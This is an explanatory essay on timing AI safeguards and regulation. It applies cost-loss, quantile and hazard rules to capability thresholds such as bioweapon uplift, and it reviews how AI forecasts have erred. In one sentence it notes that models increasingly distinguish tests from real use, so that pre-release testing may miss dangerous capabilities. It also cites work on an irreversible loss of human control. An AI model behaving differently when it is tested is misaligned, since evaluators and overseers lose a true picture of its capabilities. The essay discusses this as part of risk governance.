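# When to impose AI safeguards and regulation: the costs of acting too early and too late

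## What it means for a safeguard to come too early or too late

An AI safeguard is a measure that limits what an AI model will do, who may use it, or how a company may build and release it. It can be technical, such as a filter that blocks a model's answers to questions about nerve agents, or legal, such as a duty to test a model before its release. Companies and governments often adopt the more demanding safeguards against dangers they expect from future models, so they have to choose when each one takes effect. A safeguard that takes effect years before the danger burdens people who gain nothing from it in the meantime, while one that takes effect after the danger arrives leaves people exposed until then, and some kinds of harm can happen quickly. Nobody knows when the danger will arrive, so choosing the date involves guessing, and people who agree on the danger and the remedy can still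 disagree about when to start.

### Thresholds, dates and forecasts

Developers usually describe a future danger as a dangerous capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. The most familiar example is help with biological weapons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets one threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education acquire, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model below that threshold might recite facts from a textbook, while one above it could guide such a person through work that otherwise needs an expert.

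The crossing date, *T*, is the date on which a model first has the capability in question. Nobody can know it in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors, finds it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, and each of those paths would put the crossing at a different time. A useful forecast of *T* therefore spreads probability over many dates. This forecast distribution is called *F*, and *F*(*t*) is the probability that the crossing falls on or before date *t*. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a crossing within 6 months, 50% within 18 months and 90% within 48 months, then *F*(6) is 0.10, *F*(18) is 0.50 and *F*(48) is 0.90. Crossings within the first 6 months make up the early tail of this forecast, and crossings after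 48 months make up the late tail. Each tail has a 10% probability.

The in-force date, *s*, is the date a safeguard or rule starts to operate, which can be long after the decision to introduce it. European lawmakers adopted the EU's AI Act in 2024, but the European Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's briefing on the report of that name. Major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, as Bengio and colleagues point out, while the best models improve noticeably from month to month. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology. If a legislature waits until month 18 of the forecast above, the median date, and then needs two and a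 half years to bring a rule into force, the rule starts in month 48. By then, on the forecaster's numbers, there is a 90% chance that the crossing has already happened.

### Two meanings of "premature" and two of "belated"

People who call a safeguard premature may mean that it takes effect before the danger exists, so *s* falls before *T*. Each month between the two dates, society bears the restriction cost, *c*, and gets no protection. This cost includes the burden on developers and the benefits that users lose. Even a narrow safeguard has such a cost. The filters that Anthropic placed on its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 add some computation to normal use and, as Anthropic concedes, may occasionally catch legitimate questions.

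Critics who say a rule comes too early may also mean that it takes effect before anyone knows which rule would work, even if the danger is already real. Some governments, for instance, use the amount of computation that went into training a model to decide whether it faces extra duties. Developers have since found that they can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers (inference-time scaling), and Bengio and colleagues warn that this may weaken such rules. Unlike a sound rule that precedes its danger, which becomes useful once the danger arrives, a badly designed rule stays useless until somebody rewrites it.

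"Belated" has a similar ambiguity. Most often it means that the safeguard takes effect after the danger exists, with *T* before *s*. The exposure harm, *H*, is the harm that society should expect per month during that gap. Some dangers are better described by a one-off loss, *L*, which society suffers once if no safeguard is in force at the crossing. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, notes that industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, and that the cleanup mostly worked. But it counts catching up as success only where nature can absorb the damage without collapsing suddenly or irreversibly. Exhaust fumes do damage month by month, so a late rule still prevents later damage. If an attacker has already released a pathogen and started a pandemic, a filter that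 takes effect the following month cannot prevent that loss.

A rule can also come too late because nobody can steer the technology, or the industry around it, any longer, and this can happen before the danger arrives. Open-weight models are the clearest case in AI. Their developers publish the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, and nobody can recall them afterwards. Among the highest-performing AI tools for biology, one study that Bengio and colleagues cite rated 23% as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another found that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. A law requiring safeguards on such tools now would not reach the copies that people have already downloaded. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares this to closing borders in a pandemic, which is most effective, and easiest to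 justify, while information is still poor. Once the disease has spread too far to contain, better information is available but closing borders no longer does much good.

A single rule can be early in one of these ways and late in another. The EU's AI Act assigns its heaviest duties for general-purpose models partly on the basis of training computation. Its drafters chose that measure before inference-time scaling became a major source of progress, so in that respect they acted before anyone knew which rule would work. But the Act may have come late for the danger of biological weapons. Claude Opus 4 was on the market more than a year before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for such models, and Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

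### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the classic account of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is young, people can control it but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

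Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that it has or will have them and are able to change it. Collingridge thought that society often lacks the knowledge, the ability, or both. His example was the car. In 1908 the design and use of cars would have been easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later the effects were plain, but change had become hard. Collingridge called this growing difficulty entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the original one, so changing it means changing them too, and companies and users with an interest in keeping it resist change.

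To deal with this problem, Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct. People can discover a mistake in such a decision quickly and cheaply, and can undo it at little expense. He had much less faith in forecasting, because he thought people decide about a new technology in ignorance, without knowing even the range of possible outcomes. Genus and Stirling report that he objected to methods that cover up this ignorance with probabilities.

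That objection counts against any plan that starts from *F*, but Croy has a good reply. Decisions that are easy to correct cost extra, and a developer cannot spend everything on finding and undoing errors. Deciding how much to spend on correctability requires some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which is already a prediction. Croy adds that what we know about most technologies falls somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. This seems right for crossing dates. A rough judgement that a crossing is more likely within three years than after twenty is enough to reject some plans, though Collingridge's distrust of prediction is still a reason not to rely on the exact shape of the curve. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) names flexible regulation and earlier prediction as the two ways out of the dilemma.

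The historical record is also less bleak than the strongest form of the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that regulators have done well where a technology was new but its route to harm was familiar, as with known pollutants. They have struggled with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits general-purpose AI. AI help with biological weapons partly fits both cases. It is hard to specify what a model can do for an attacker, but the attacker still needs physical materials, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders however capable AI is.

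Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" closely related to Collingridge's problem. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about the risks is slow to emerge. Policymakers who act on thin evidence may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures, which can themselves become entrenched. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society vulnerable. Evidence about biological weapons is slow to emerge because researchers who test directly whether a model helps people make one risk breaking national security laws or international treaties. They often study harmless substitutes instead, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Developers know more than outsiders about how their models perform, and much of that information stays inside the companies.

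Both dilemmas warn against acting before one knows enough, but they describe different penalties for delay. Collingridge worried that society would lose the ability to control a technology, while Bengio and colleagues worry most about the harm people may suffer during the wait. Neither dilemma gives much weight to the burden of a well-designed rule that takes effect before there is anything to protect against. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, observe that Collingridge was "not very specific" about what he meant by "early" and "late". Citing his dilemma in a debate about AI therefore settles little until the speaker explains which kind of "early" or "late" they mean.

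### Why nobody can simply act at the right moment

Governments and companies can try to avoid acting too early or too late by introducing a safeguard when a model crosses a capability threshold. Several developers have adopted policies along these lines. Under an if-then commitment, a company promises to apply stricter safeguards if a model passes a certain capability level. Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 on this principle. Such a promise needs no date, but the company still has to find out whether the model has crossed the threshold.

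In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI could not tell whether some of their new models required stronger safeguards, even with the best possible access to them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter protections while stating that it had not yet determined whether the model required them. It added that it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing placed the model below the threshold, so the decision was correctable, as Collingridge favoured. The same year, OpenAI activated the safeguards for its "High capability" level for the first time, for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking, and called this a precaution in the absence of definitive evidence.

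The tests gave mixed results. According to Bengio and colleagues, one OpenAI model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. But early studies comparing people working with and without an AI model found little or no benefit on tasks resembling weapons work, and only a more recent one found substantial help. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testing before release could miss a dangerous capability. Later events do not necessarily establish when a capability emerged either. In September 2026, Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026). This is evidence that people attempt such things, but it does not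 show when a model first became able to give them significant help.

Even a perfect test would leave a gap before safeguards were in force, because they take time to build. Anthropic decided to prepare its stricter protections after releasing an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it had judged not to need them. It expected to refine the protections repeatedly and wanted an early start. For a safeguard to be in force on the crossing date, someone has to decide on it beforehand, based only on a forecast.

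Choosing *s* in this way risks two errors: acting against a danger that doesn't exist (a false alarm) and failing to act against a real one (a miss). Reducing one tends to increase the other. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models a market of private regulators for AI companies, finds that regulators who deter more unsafe behaviour are often also more likely to slow companies down where the risks are low.

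When the choice is about a start date, each error also has a duration. Suppose a government uses the earlier forecast and starts its safeguard at the median date, month 18. There is a 50% chance that the crossing comes first. If it comes in month 6, society bears the exposure harm *H* for 12 months, or suffers the loss *L*. If it comes in month 48, society bears the restriction cost *c* for 30 months before it needs the protection. Starting in month 6 would cut the chance of a miss from 50% to 10%, but if the crossing came in month 48, the false alarm would last 42 months instead of 30. Whether the earlier start is better depends on how large *c* is relative to *H* and *L*, and on how much the government could learn by waiting.

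## How the two costs pick a date from the forecast

A government choosing between month 6 and month 18 can weigh the effects of waiting one more month. Waiting avoids a month of restriction if the crossing has not happened yet, but adds a month of harm if it has. Early in the forecast, the crossing has probably not happened, so waiting is better on average. The crossing becomes more likely to have happened as the months pass, and the best date to start is when the expected harm from waiting another month equals the expected benefit.

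### When lateness costs something every month

Suppose that each month early costs *a* and each month late costs *b*. A safeguard that starts at *s* costs *a* × (*T* − *s*) if the crossing date *T* comes after *s*, and *b* × (*s* − *T*) if it comes before. A planner averages these costs over the forecast and picks the start date with the lowest average.

Consider a short postponement of the start. With probability 1 − *F*(*s*) the crossing is still to come, and the postponement saves *a* per month. With probability *F*(*s*) the crossing has already happened, and the postponement adds *b* per month. For each month of postponement, expected cost therefore changes by

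*b* × *F*(*s*) − *a* × (1 − *F*(*s*)).

This change is negative while *F*(*s*) is small and positive once *F*(*s*) is large. Since *F* never falls, expected cost declines up to some date and rises after it. The lowest point is where the change is zero, which gives the quantile rule:

*F*(*s*) = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

A quantile of the forecast is the date by which the crossing has a given probability of happening; the median is the 50% quantile. Only the *a*/(*a* + *b*) quantile matters for the choice of date. If *a*/(*a* + *b*) is 10%, two forecasters who agree that there is a 10% chance of a crossing by month 6 should both pick month 6, even if they disagree about everything after that.

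A month early costs society the restriction cost, so *a* = *c*. A month late costs slightly less than the exposure harm *H*, because society also escapes the restriction for that month, which a punctual safeguard would have imposed. So *b* = *H* − *c*, the sum *a* + *b* is simply *H*, and the quantile rule becomes the cost-loss rule:

*F*(*s*) = *c* / *H*.

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a month and prevents $10 million of expected harm a month once the capability exists. It should be in force when the chance that the capability already exists reaches 10%, which is month 6 in the previous section's forecast (10% by month 6, 50% by month 18, 90% by month 48). If the safeguard cost $5 million a month, the date would be month 18, and at $9 million it would be month 48. People who agree on the forecast but disagree about the safeguard's cost can therefore choose dates three and a half years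 apart.

Treating each month as a separate decision gives the same answer. Having the safeguard in force during month *t* costs *c* for certain. Going without it costs *H* with probability *F*(*t*). The safeguard is worth having whenever *F*(*t*) × *H* exceeds *c*, even if nobody knows whether the crossing has happened. By this rule, Anthropic was right to switch on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 if the probability that the model had crossed the threshold was above *c*/*H*. That ratio might be a few percent for a low-cost filter against a grave harm.

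### Where the rule comes from

Economists and engineers have found this rule several times while working on other problems. The best-known version is the newsvendor problem, in which a vendor buys papers at $5, sells them at $7 and cannot return the leftovers. The vendor loses $5 on each unsold copy and misses out on $2 for each sale lost to a shortage, so the vendor should stock just enough papers to have a 2/7 chance, about 29%, of meeting all the demand. Francis Edgeworth used similar reasoning in 1888 to work out how much cash a bank should keep for withdrawals.

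Meteorologists call this rule the cost-loss model. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces it to Ångström's work in 1922 and applies the month-by-month argument above to weather. Protection is worthwhile when the probability of the bad event exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. The ratios Richardson collects from practice are low: 0.03 for raisin growers, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists, and 0.125 for road authorities deciding whether to grit in winter. A road authority with that ratio should grit whenever the probability of ice exceeds 12.5%, which will include many nights when no ice forms. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) still uses the model to judge whether its forecasts of extreme rain, made up to six hours ahead, would save users money.

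*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) extends the weather version from a yes-or-no choice to a choice of how much protection to buy. Each unit of unneeded protection costs *C*, and each missing unit costs *L* − *C*, where *L* is the loss per unit. These correspond to *c* and *H* − *c*. The paper adds that users can take a forecast at face value only if it is reliable, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. This condition applies equally to AI.

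In economics, the rule grew out of work on forecasting when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. Granger (1969), in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, showed that a forecaster facing such costs should shift the forecast away from the mean when the uncertainty is bell-shaped. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction under Asymmetric Loss*, derived the formula *F* = *a*/(*a* + *b*) for costs that rise linearly with the size of the error in each direction, whatever the shape of the uncertainty.

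Transport economists apply it to the choice of a time. In *The value of reliability*, Fosgerau and Karlström (2010) study a traveller who must set off without knowing how long the trip will take. They find that the best probability of arriving late is above zero and equals a ratio of the two scheduling costs. Likewise, if *c*/*H* is 0.1, planners who make no mistakes and have a perfectly calibrated forecast will still introduce safeguards too late one time in ten, so a single late safeguard is weak evidence of bad planning.

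### How the spread of the forecast moves the date

A lognormal forecast with a median of 24 months illustrates the effect of uncertainty. The logarithm of the crossing date follows a bell curve, so the date itself has a short early tail and a long late one. The forecast's width depends on the log-spread, the standard deviation of that logarithm. The middle 80% of the probability runs from month 12.6 to month 45.6 with a log-spread of 0.5, and from month 6.7 to month 86.5 with a log-spread of 1.0. The start date for any cost-loss ratio *c*/*H* is 24 × exp(log-spread × *z*), where *z* is the point on a standard bell curve with a probability of *c*/*H* below it (−1.28 for a ratio of 0.1, and 0.25 for 0.6).

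| Cost-loss ratio *c*/*H* | Start date, log-spread 0.5 | Start date, log-spread 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | month 7.5 | month 2.3 |
| 0.1 | month 12.6 | month 6.7 |
| 0.3 | month 18.5 | month 14.2 |
| 0.5 | month 24 | month 24 |
| 0.6 | month 27.2 | month 30.9 |
| 0.9 | month 45.6 | month 86.5 |

When acting too late is the worse error (a ratio below 0.5), a wider forecast moves the date earlier. At a ratio of 0.1, doubling the log-spread moves it six months earlier. When acting too early is the worse error, a wider forecast moves the date later, by nearly four months at a ratio of 0.6. Uncertainty about timing is therefore a reason to wait or to hurry only when combined with a judgment about which error is worse.

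This pattern depends on holding the median fixed. Two people who both say they have become less certain can mean different changes, because one may keep the same median date and the other the same average date. A lognormal forecast has a long late tail, so widening it while keeping the same average makes the median earlier. With a log-spread of 0.5, the average is month 27.2. If the log-spread rises to 1.0 and the average stays there, the median falls to month 16.5, and the date for a ratio of 0.6 moves earlier, from month 27.2 to month 21.3.

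Choosing the wrong quantile can more than double the expected cost, measured here in months of restriction cost beyond what perfect timing would cost. With *c*/*H* at 0.1 and a log-spread of 0.5, the expected cost is 17 months for starting at the best date, month 12.6, compared with 27 for starting today and 39 for starting at the median. With a log-spread of 1.0, the figures are 35 for the best date, 40 for today and 73 for the median. In both cases, waiting until the median is worse than starting today. People nevertheless seem drawn to the middle, since in laboratory versions of the newsvendor problem they order too close to average demand. If officials behave similarly, they will choose dates too near the median, which is too late for low-cost safeguards against serious harm.

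A fixed safety margin is a poor substitute for calculating the date. Christoffersen and Diebold show that the best margin grows with the uncertainty, so a margin that suits average uncertainty is too large when uncertainty is low, and can then do worse than no margin. In the lognormal example, suppose a regulator with a ratio of 0.1 settles on month 6.7 when the log-spread is 1.0. Better evidence then narrows the spread to 0.1, with the median still at 24 months. Keeping month 6.7 now has an expected loss equivalent to 17.5 months of restriction, compared with 9.1 for starting at the median. A regulator who learns that the crossing is close to month 24 should start later.

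### When lateness costs one large loss

A one-off loss *L*, such as a pandemic from a released pathogen, changes the effect of a short postponement. If the crossing has already happened, further delay costs nothing more. If it has not, a month's delay saves *c* but runs the risk that the crossing comes during that month. That risk is the hazard rate, *h*(*s*): the probability of a crossing in the next month, given that there has been none so far. The expected loss from a month's delay is *h*(*s*) × *L*, and the safeguard should start when this reaches *c*:

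*h*(*s*) = *c* / *L*.

Here *L* is net of anything the safeguard would go on costing after the crossing.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) shows that a hazard of 0.01 a month accumulates to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of the event within the year is 1 − *e*^(−0.12), or about 11%. Gan is writing about an irreversible loss of human control, and discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap that risk at, for example, 1% a month per company. Under the hazard rule, anyone who would start a safeguard when the hazard reaches 1% a month, and no sooner, is treating the loss as equal to 100 months of restriction.

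The hazard rule gives a sensible start date only if the hazard is rising. Waiting is then better until *h* reaches *c*/*L*, and worse after that. If the hazard is constant, the comparison between *h* and *c*/*L* is the same every month, so the best choice is either to start now or never to start. With a constant hazard of 2% a month, for example, the safeguard should start today if *c*/*L* is 1% and never if it is 3%.

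Maintenance engineers face a similar problem when they decide at what age to replace a part that still works. An unexpected breakdown costs more than a planned replacement, but replacing parts too often is wasteful. *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* (2026) notes that a single best replacement age exists if the hazard of failure increases without limit. Denardo and Fox (1966), in *Nonoptimality of Planned Replacement in Intervals of Decreasing Failure Rate*, prove that it is never best to schedule a replacement while the failure rate is falling. Similarly, the moment when a falling hazard crosses *c*/*L* is a bad time to impose a safeguard, because the months when protection was worth its cost have just ended.

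Whether the hazard of an AI crossing rises depends partly on how far ahead one looks. Gan's model supports a rising hazard in the near term, because danger grows with capability, and capability grows slowly at first and then quickly as better models speed up research. Under a lognormal forecast, the hazard rises and later falls, because if years pass without a crossing, the obstacle was probably harder than it looked. With a median of 24 months, the hazard peaks at 7.7% a month around month 42 if the log-spread is 0.5, and at 3.5% a month around month 15 if the log-spread is 1.0.

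If *L* equals 50 months of restriction, so that *c*/*L* is 0.02, the safeguard should start in month 10.4 with the narrower forecast and in month 3.8 with the wider one. The chance of being late falls from 4.7% with the narrower forecast to 3.3% with the wider one, whereas the quantile rule keeps that chance the same however wide the forecast is. *Travel-Time Uncertainty, Departure Time Choice, and the Cost of the Morning Commute* (Noland and Small, 1995) found the same overcompensation in a model where some commuters respond to greater uncertainty by leaving so much earlier that they are late less often.

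A wide forecast can also make the rule misleading. Suppose *L* is 33.3 months of restriction, so *c*/*L* is 0.03, and the log-spread is still 1.0. The hazard rises above 3% around month 7 and falls back below it around month 35. A safeguard that starts in month 7 and stays until the crossing has an expected cost of 36.5 months of restriction, compared with 33.3 for no safeguard. It does worse because the forecast has a long late tail, so the safeguard may run for many years before the crossing. Starting it in month 7 and removing it in month 35 if the crossing has not happened has an expected cost of 31.6, the lowest of the three. For a danger of this kind, a safeguard may be worth introducing only if it can be withdrawn.

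Many real dangers combine a monthly harm with a sudden loss. Noland and Small's commuters pay for each minute of lateness and also a fixed penalty for being late at all. The same reasoning about a short postponement gives the combined rule for safeguards:

*L* × *h*(*s*) + *b* × *F*(*s*) / (1 − *F*(*s*)) = *c*.

With no one-off loss, this reduces to the quantile rule, and with no monthly harm, it reduces to the hazard rule. In the example with *c*/*H* at 0.1 and a log-spread of 0.5, adding a one-off loss worth 50 months of restriction moves the start from month 12.6 to month 9.3. In the simplest case of Noland and Small's model, all delays up to some maximum are equally likely, so a large enough lateness penalty makes commuters leave early enough that they cannot be late. A lognormal forecast has no such limit, so any start after today leaves some chance of being late.

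### Relaxing the assumptions

If people could recognise the crossing at once and switch on a safeguard the same day, they would need no forecast. If they recognise it at once but take a month to respond, and *c*/*H* is 0.1, starting ahead of the crossing is worthwhile only when the chance of a crossing within a month reaches about 11%. With a log-spread of 0.5 it never does, so the best plan is to watch and react, with a loss equivalent to 9 months of restriction instead of 17. If the response takes eight months, the loss from watching and reacting rises to 72, and the best start date is back at about month 12.6. Much of the case for early safeguards therefore comes from slow institutions and unclear tests. An eight-month response also means that a start in month 12.6 needs a go-ahead in month 4.6. With a log-spread of 1.0, the go-ahead was due more than a month ago, and the best remaining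 choice is to begin now.

In practice developers get noisy evidence of a crossing. Mathematicians call this kind of problem quickest detection, and *Quickest Detection with Discretely Controlled Observations* (2012) dates the theory to work by Shiryaev in 1963. An observer watches a noisy signal for a hidden change and tries to minimise the probability of a false alarm plus a penalty for each period of delay. The best policy is to raise the alarm once the probability that the change has happened passes a threshold. *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) computes that threshold for a change that arrives at a rate of 5% per period. If the penalty for a period of delay is half the penalty for a false alarm, the observer should wait until the probability is 17%. If it is five times as large, the observer should act at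 1.1%. An observer with no signal would act at 9.1% and 1.0% respectively. The prospect of better evidence therefore justifies waiting much longer when the penalty for delay is small, but hardly any longer when it is large.

If a safeguard removes only a share *e* of the harm, each month in force after the crossing prevents *eH* instead of *H*, and the rule becomes *F*(*s*) = *c*/(*eH*). With *c*/*H* at 0.1, a filter that stops half the harm should start when the chance that the crossing has happened reaches 20%, which is month 15.8 with a log-spread of 0.5 and month 10.3 with 1.0. A less effective safeguard should start later than a more effective one with the same cost. At this ratio of *c* to *H*, a safeguard that removes less than a tenth of the harm should not start at all.

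**Thresholds that no model ever crosses.** The lognormal forecast assumes that the crossing eventually comes. If there is only a probability *q* that it ever does, *F* levels off at *q* instead of rising to 1. A *q* of one half moves the start date from month 12.6 to month 15.8, the same change as for a safeguard that works half the time. A safeguard with a cost-loss ratio above *q* should never start. Someone who thinks a danger has a 5% chance of ever becoming real can therefore consistently reject a safeguard with a ratio of 0.1 and accept one with a ratio of 0.01. If the crossing may never come, the hazard must eventually fall, because each month without a crossing makes it more likely that there will never be one. Safeguards against one-off losses therefore need a review date.

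**Costs that change over time.** Restricting models costs more as they become more useful. The month-by-month version of the rule accounts for this, since it compares *F*(*t*) with each month's cost-loss ratio and keeps the safeguard in force whenever *F*(*t*) is higher. With a log-spread of 0.5, if the ratio starts at 0.1 and *c* grows by 3% a month while *H* stays constant, the start moves from month 12.6 to month 14.4. The safeguard should be lifted around month 77, when it begins to cost more than it saves. But *H* is likely to grow too, because a more useful model has more users, some of whom may be dangerous. If *c* and *H* grow at the same rate, the ratio stays at 0.1 and the start stays at month 12.6.

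The harm may also grow with the length of the delay. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* argues that in complex systems the costs of late intervention often multiply, while those of early intervention tend to grow in a straight line. The argument is theoretical, but if it is right, a constant *b* understates the case for starting early. Christoffersen and Diebold solve a version of this problem in which the cost of errors in one direction grows exponentially with their size. For a bell-shaped forecast, the head start then grows with the square of the standard deviation. If the average crossing date is month 24 and the penalty grows at an exponential rate of 0.2 a month, the best start is 3.6 months before the average for a standard deviation of 6 months, and 14.4 months before it for a standard deviation of 12 months. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the head start,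 whereas under straight-line costs it would only double it.

Richardson points out that the cost-loss model assumes a user who can put numbers on the consequences and cares only about the long-run average. That is reasonable for a road authority, whose bad guesses even out over hundreds of winter nights, but a society crosses a given AI threshold only once and has to live with the result. People willing to accept a worse average outcome to avoid the worst one can count *H* or *L* at more than its average value, which brings the date forward. How far forward is a value judgment that a better forecast can't settle.

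Except for quickest detection, the calculations here assume that the planner learns nothing new between the forecast and the start date. Fosgerau and Karlström state that their traveller gains no information by waiting. A government that expects a decisive test result next quarter has a reason to wait that *c*/*H* leaves out, and it has to weigh that reason against three more months of possible exposure.

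## What to do when the forecast itself is unreliable

The cost-loss rule uses only one point of the forecast, the date by which the probability of the crossing reaches *c*/*H*. When a safeguard costs far less than the harm it prevents, that date lies in the extreme early tail, where forecasters have the least evidence.

### Why cheap safeguards depend on the early tail

In the lognormal example with a median of 24 months, a safeguard with a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 should start at the 1st percentile. That is month 7.5 if the log-spread is 0.5 and month 2.3 if it is 1.0. The start date under the narrow forecast is 1.9 times as far away as under the wide one at a ratio of 0.1, 3.2 times at 0.01 and 4.7 times at 0.001. The more serious the harm, the more the plan depends on the spread, which people leave out when they compare only their medians.

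Underestimating the spread does more harm than overestimating it. If a planner with a ratio of 0.01 starts in month 7.5 and the wide forecast is correct, the chance of being late is 12% instead of the intended 1%. The expected loss is then about 26 months of restriction higher than for a start in month 2.3. Starting in month 2.3 when the narrow forecast is correct wastes only about 4 months. A planner who gives the two forecasts even odds should start in month 3.1, close to the wide forecast's date.

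A forecaster's track record reveals little about how accurate their forecasts of unlikely events are. If events they give a 1% chance really happen 3% of the time, they still have a 54% chance of looking faultless after 20 independent forecasts, because none of the events will have happened. Few forecasts about dangerous AI thresholds have been settled, and those are not independent of one another.

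Some people want planners to base deadlines openly on the early, unlikely end of a forecast. *AI Risk timelines* (2026), a forum post from January, argues that a treaty banning superintelligent AI should be in place by the date when the chance of artificial general intelligence reaches 10%, which it puts in 2026. A 10% deadline is right only if a month of the treaty does a tenth as much harm as it prevents. The post predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI, which implies a much lower ratio and therefore an earlier deadline, one that has already passed.

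### How AI forecasts have erred

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows that forecasts can lag behind AI progress. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several capabilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, which most experts expected to be years away although it had already happened.

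By the experts' own numbers, such an error could lead to 1,200 additional expected deaths a year, or 100 a month (an extra 1.2 percentage points of yearly risk multiplied by 100,000 deaths). A safeguard timed to the experts' forecast would have left people exposed to that risk for years.

But a model can pass a virology test without giving an attacker much help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* covers a randomised trial of whether access to AI models improves people's laboratory skills. The forecasters had expected models to pass the test later than they did, but after seeing the trial's results, most slightly lowered their predictions of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

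Forecasts have recently underestimated general AI progress too. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders expected progress slightly too soon, and what they predicted within six months tended to take between six and 18.

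Premature AI forecasts have a long history, and the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists failures from as far back as the 1950s. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) judges four of the five prominent predictions it has settled to be wrong. Neither source gives a fair error rate, because the archive collects only failures and the ledger only prominent predictions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored a whole set of forecasts from an older survey of AI experts and found that the experts had predicted six milestones too early and six too late.

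| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965: machines able to do any human work within 20 years | Not achieved by 1985 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970: average human intelligence in three to eight years | Not achieved by 1978 |
| Geoffrey Hinton: radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Did not happen |
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Did not happen |
| Survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a famous open mathematics problem around 2054 | September 2026 |
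| Todd, August 2025: 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters on Todd's panel: AI completes three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |

The AI Futures Project has erred in both directions within two years. Its scenario *AI 2027* described an AI takeoff during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. In spring 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August the group barely changed its dates and reported feeling "somewhat more confident" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

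Less than three months later, the group revised its forecast sharply. METR, an independent evaluator, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under the group's most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. All the forecasters in the group now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) made a similar revision that month in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, Patel would probably have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

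An event that a model gave a 4% chance should lower trust in the model, though it doesn't prove the model is bad. Suppose someone thought the model had a 50% chance of being sound, and that a speed-up of this size had a 30% chance of happening if the model was unsound. After the speed-up, they should put the chance that the model is sound at no more than 12%. This calculation takes METR's estimate at face value, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3.

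Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are revising their forecasts too quickly. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, but people who expect a long wait mostly doubt the next step, to AI that beats experts at everything, because that step may need data from outside AI research. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the speed-up.

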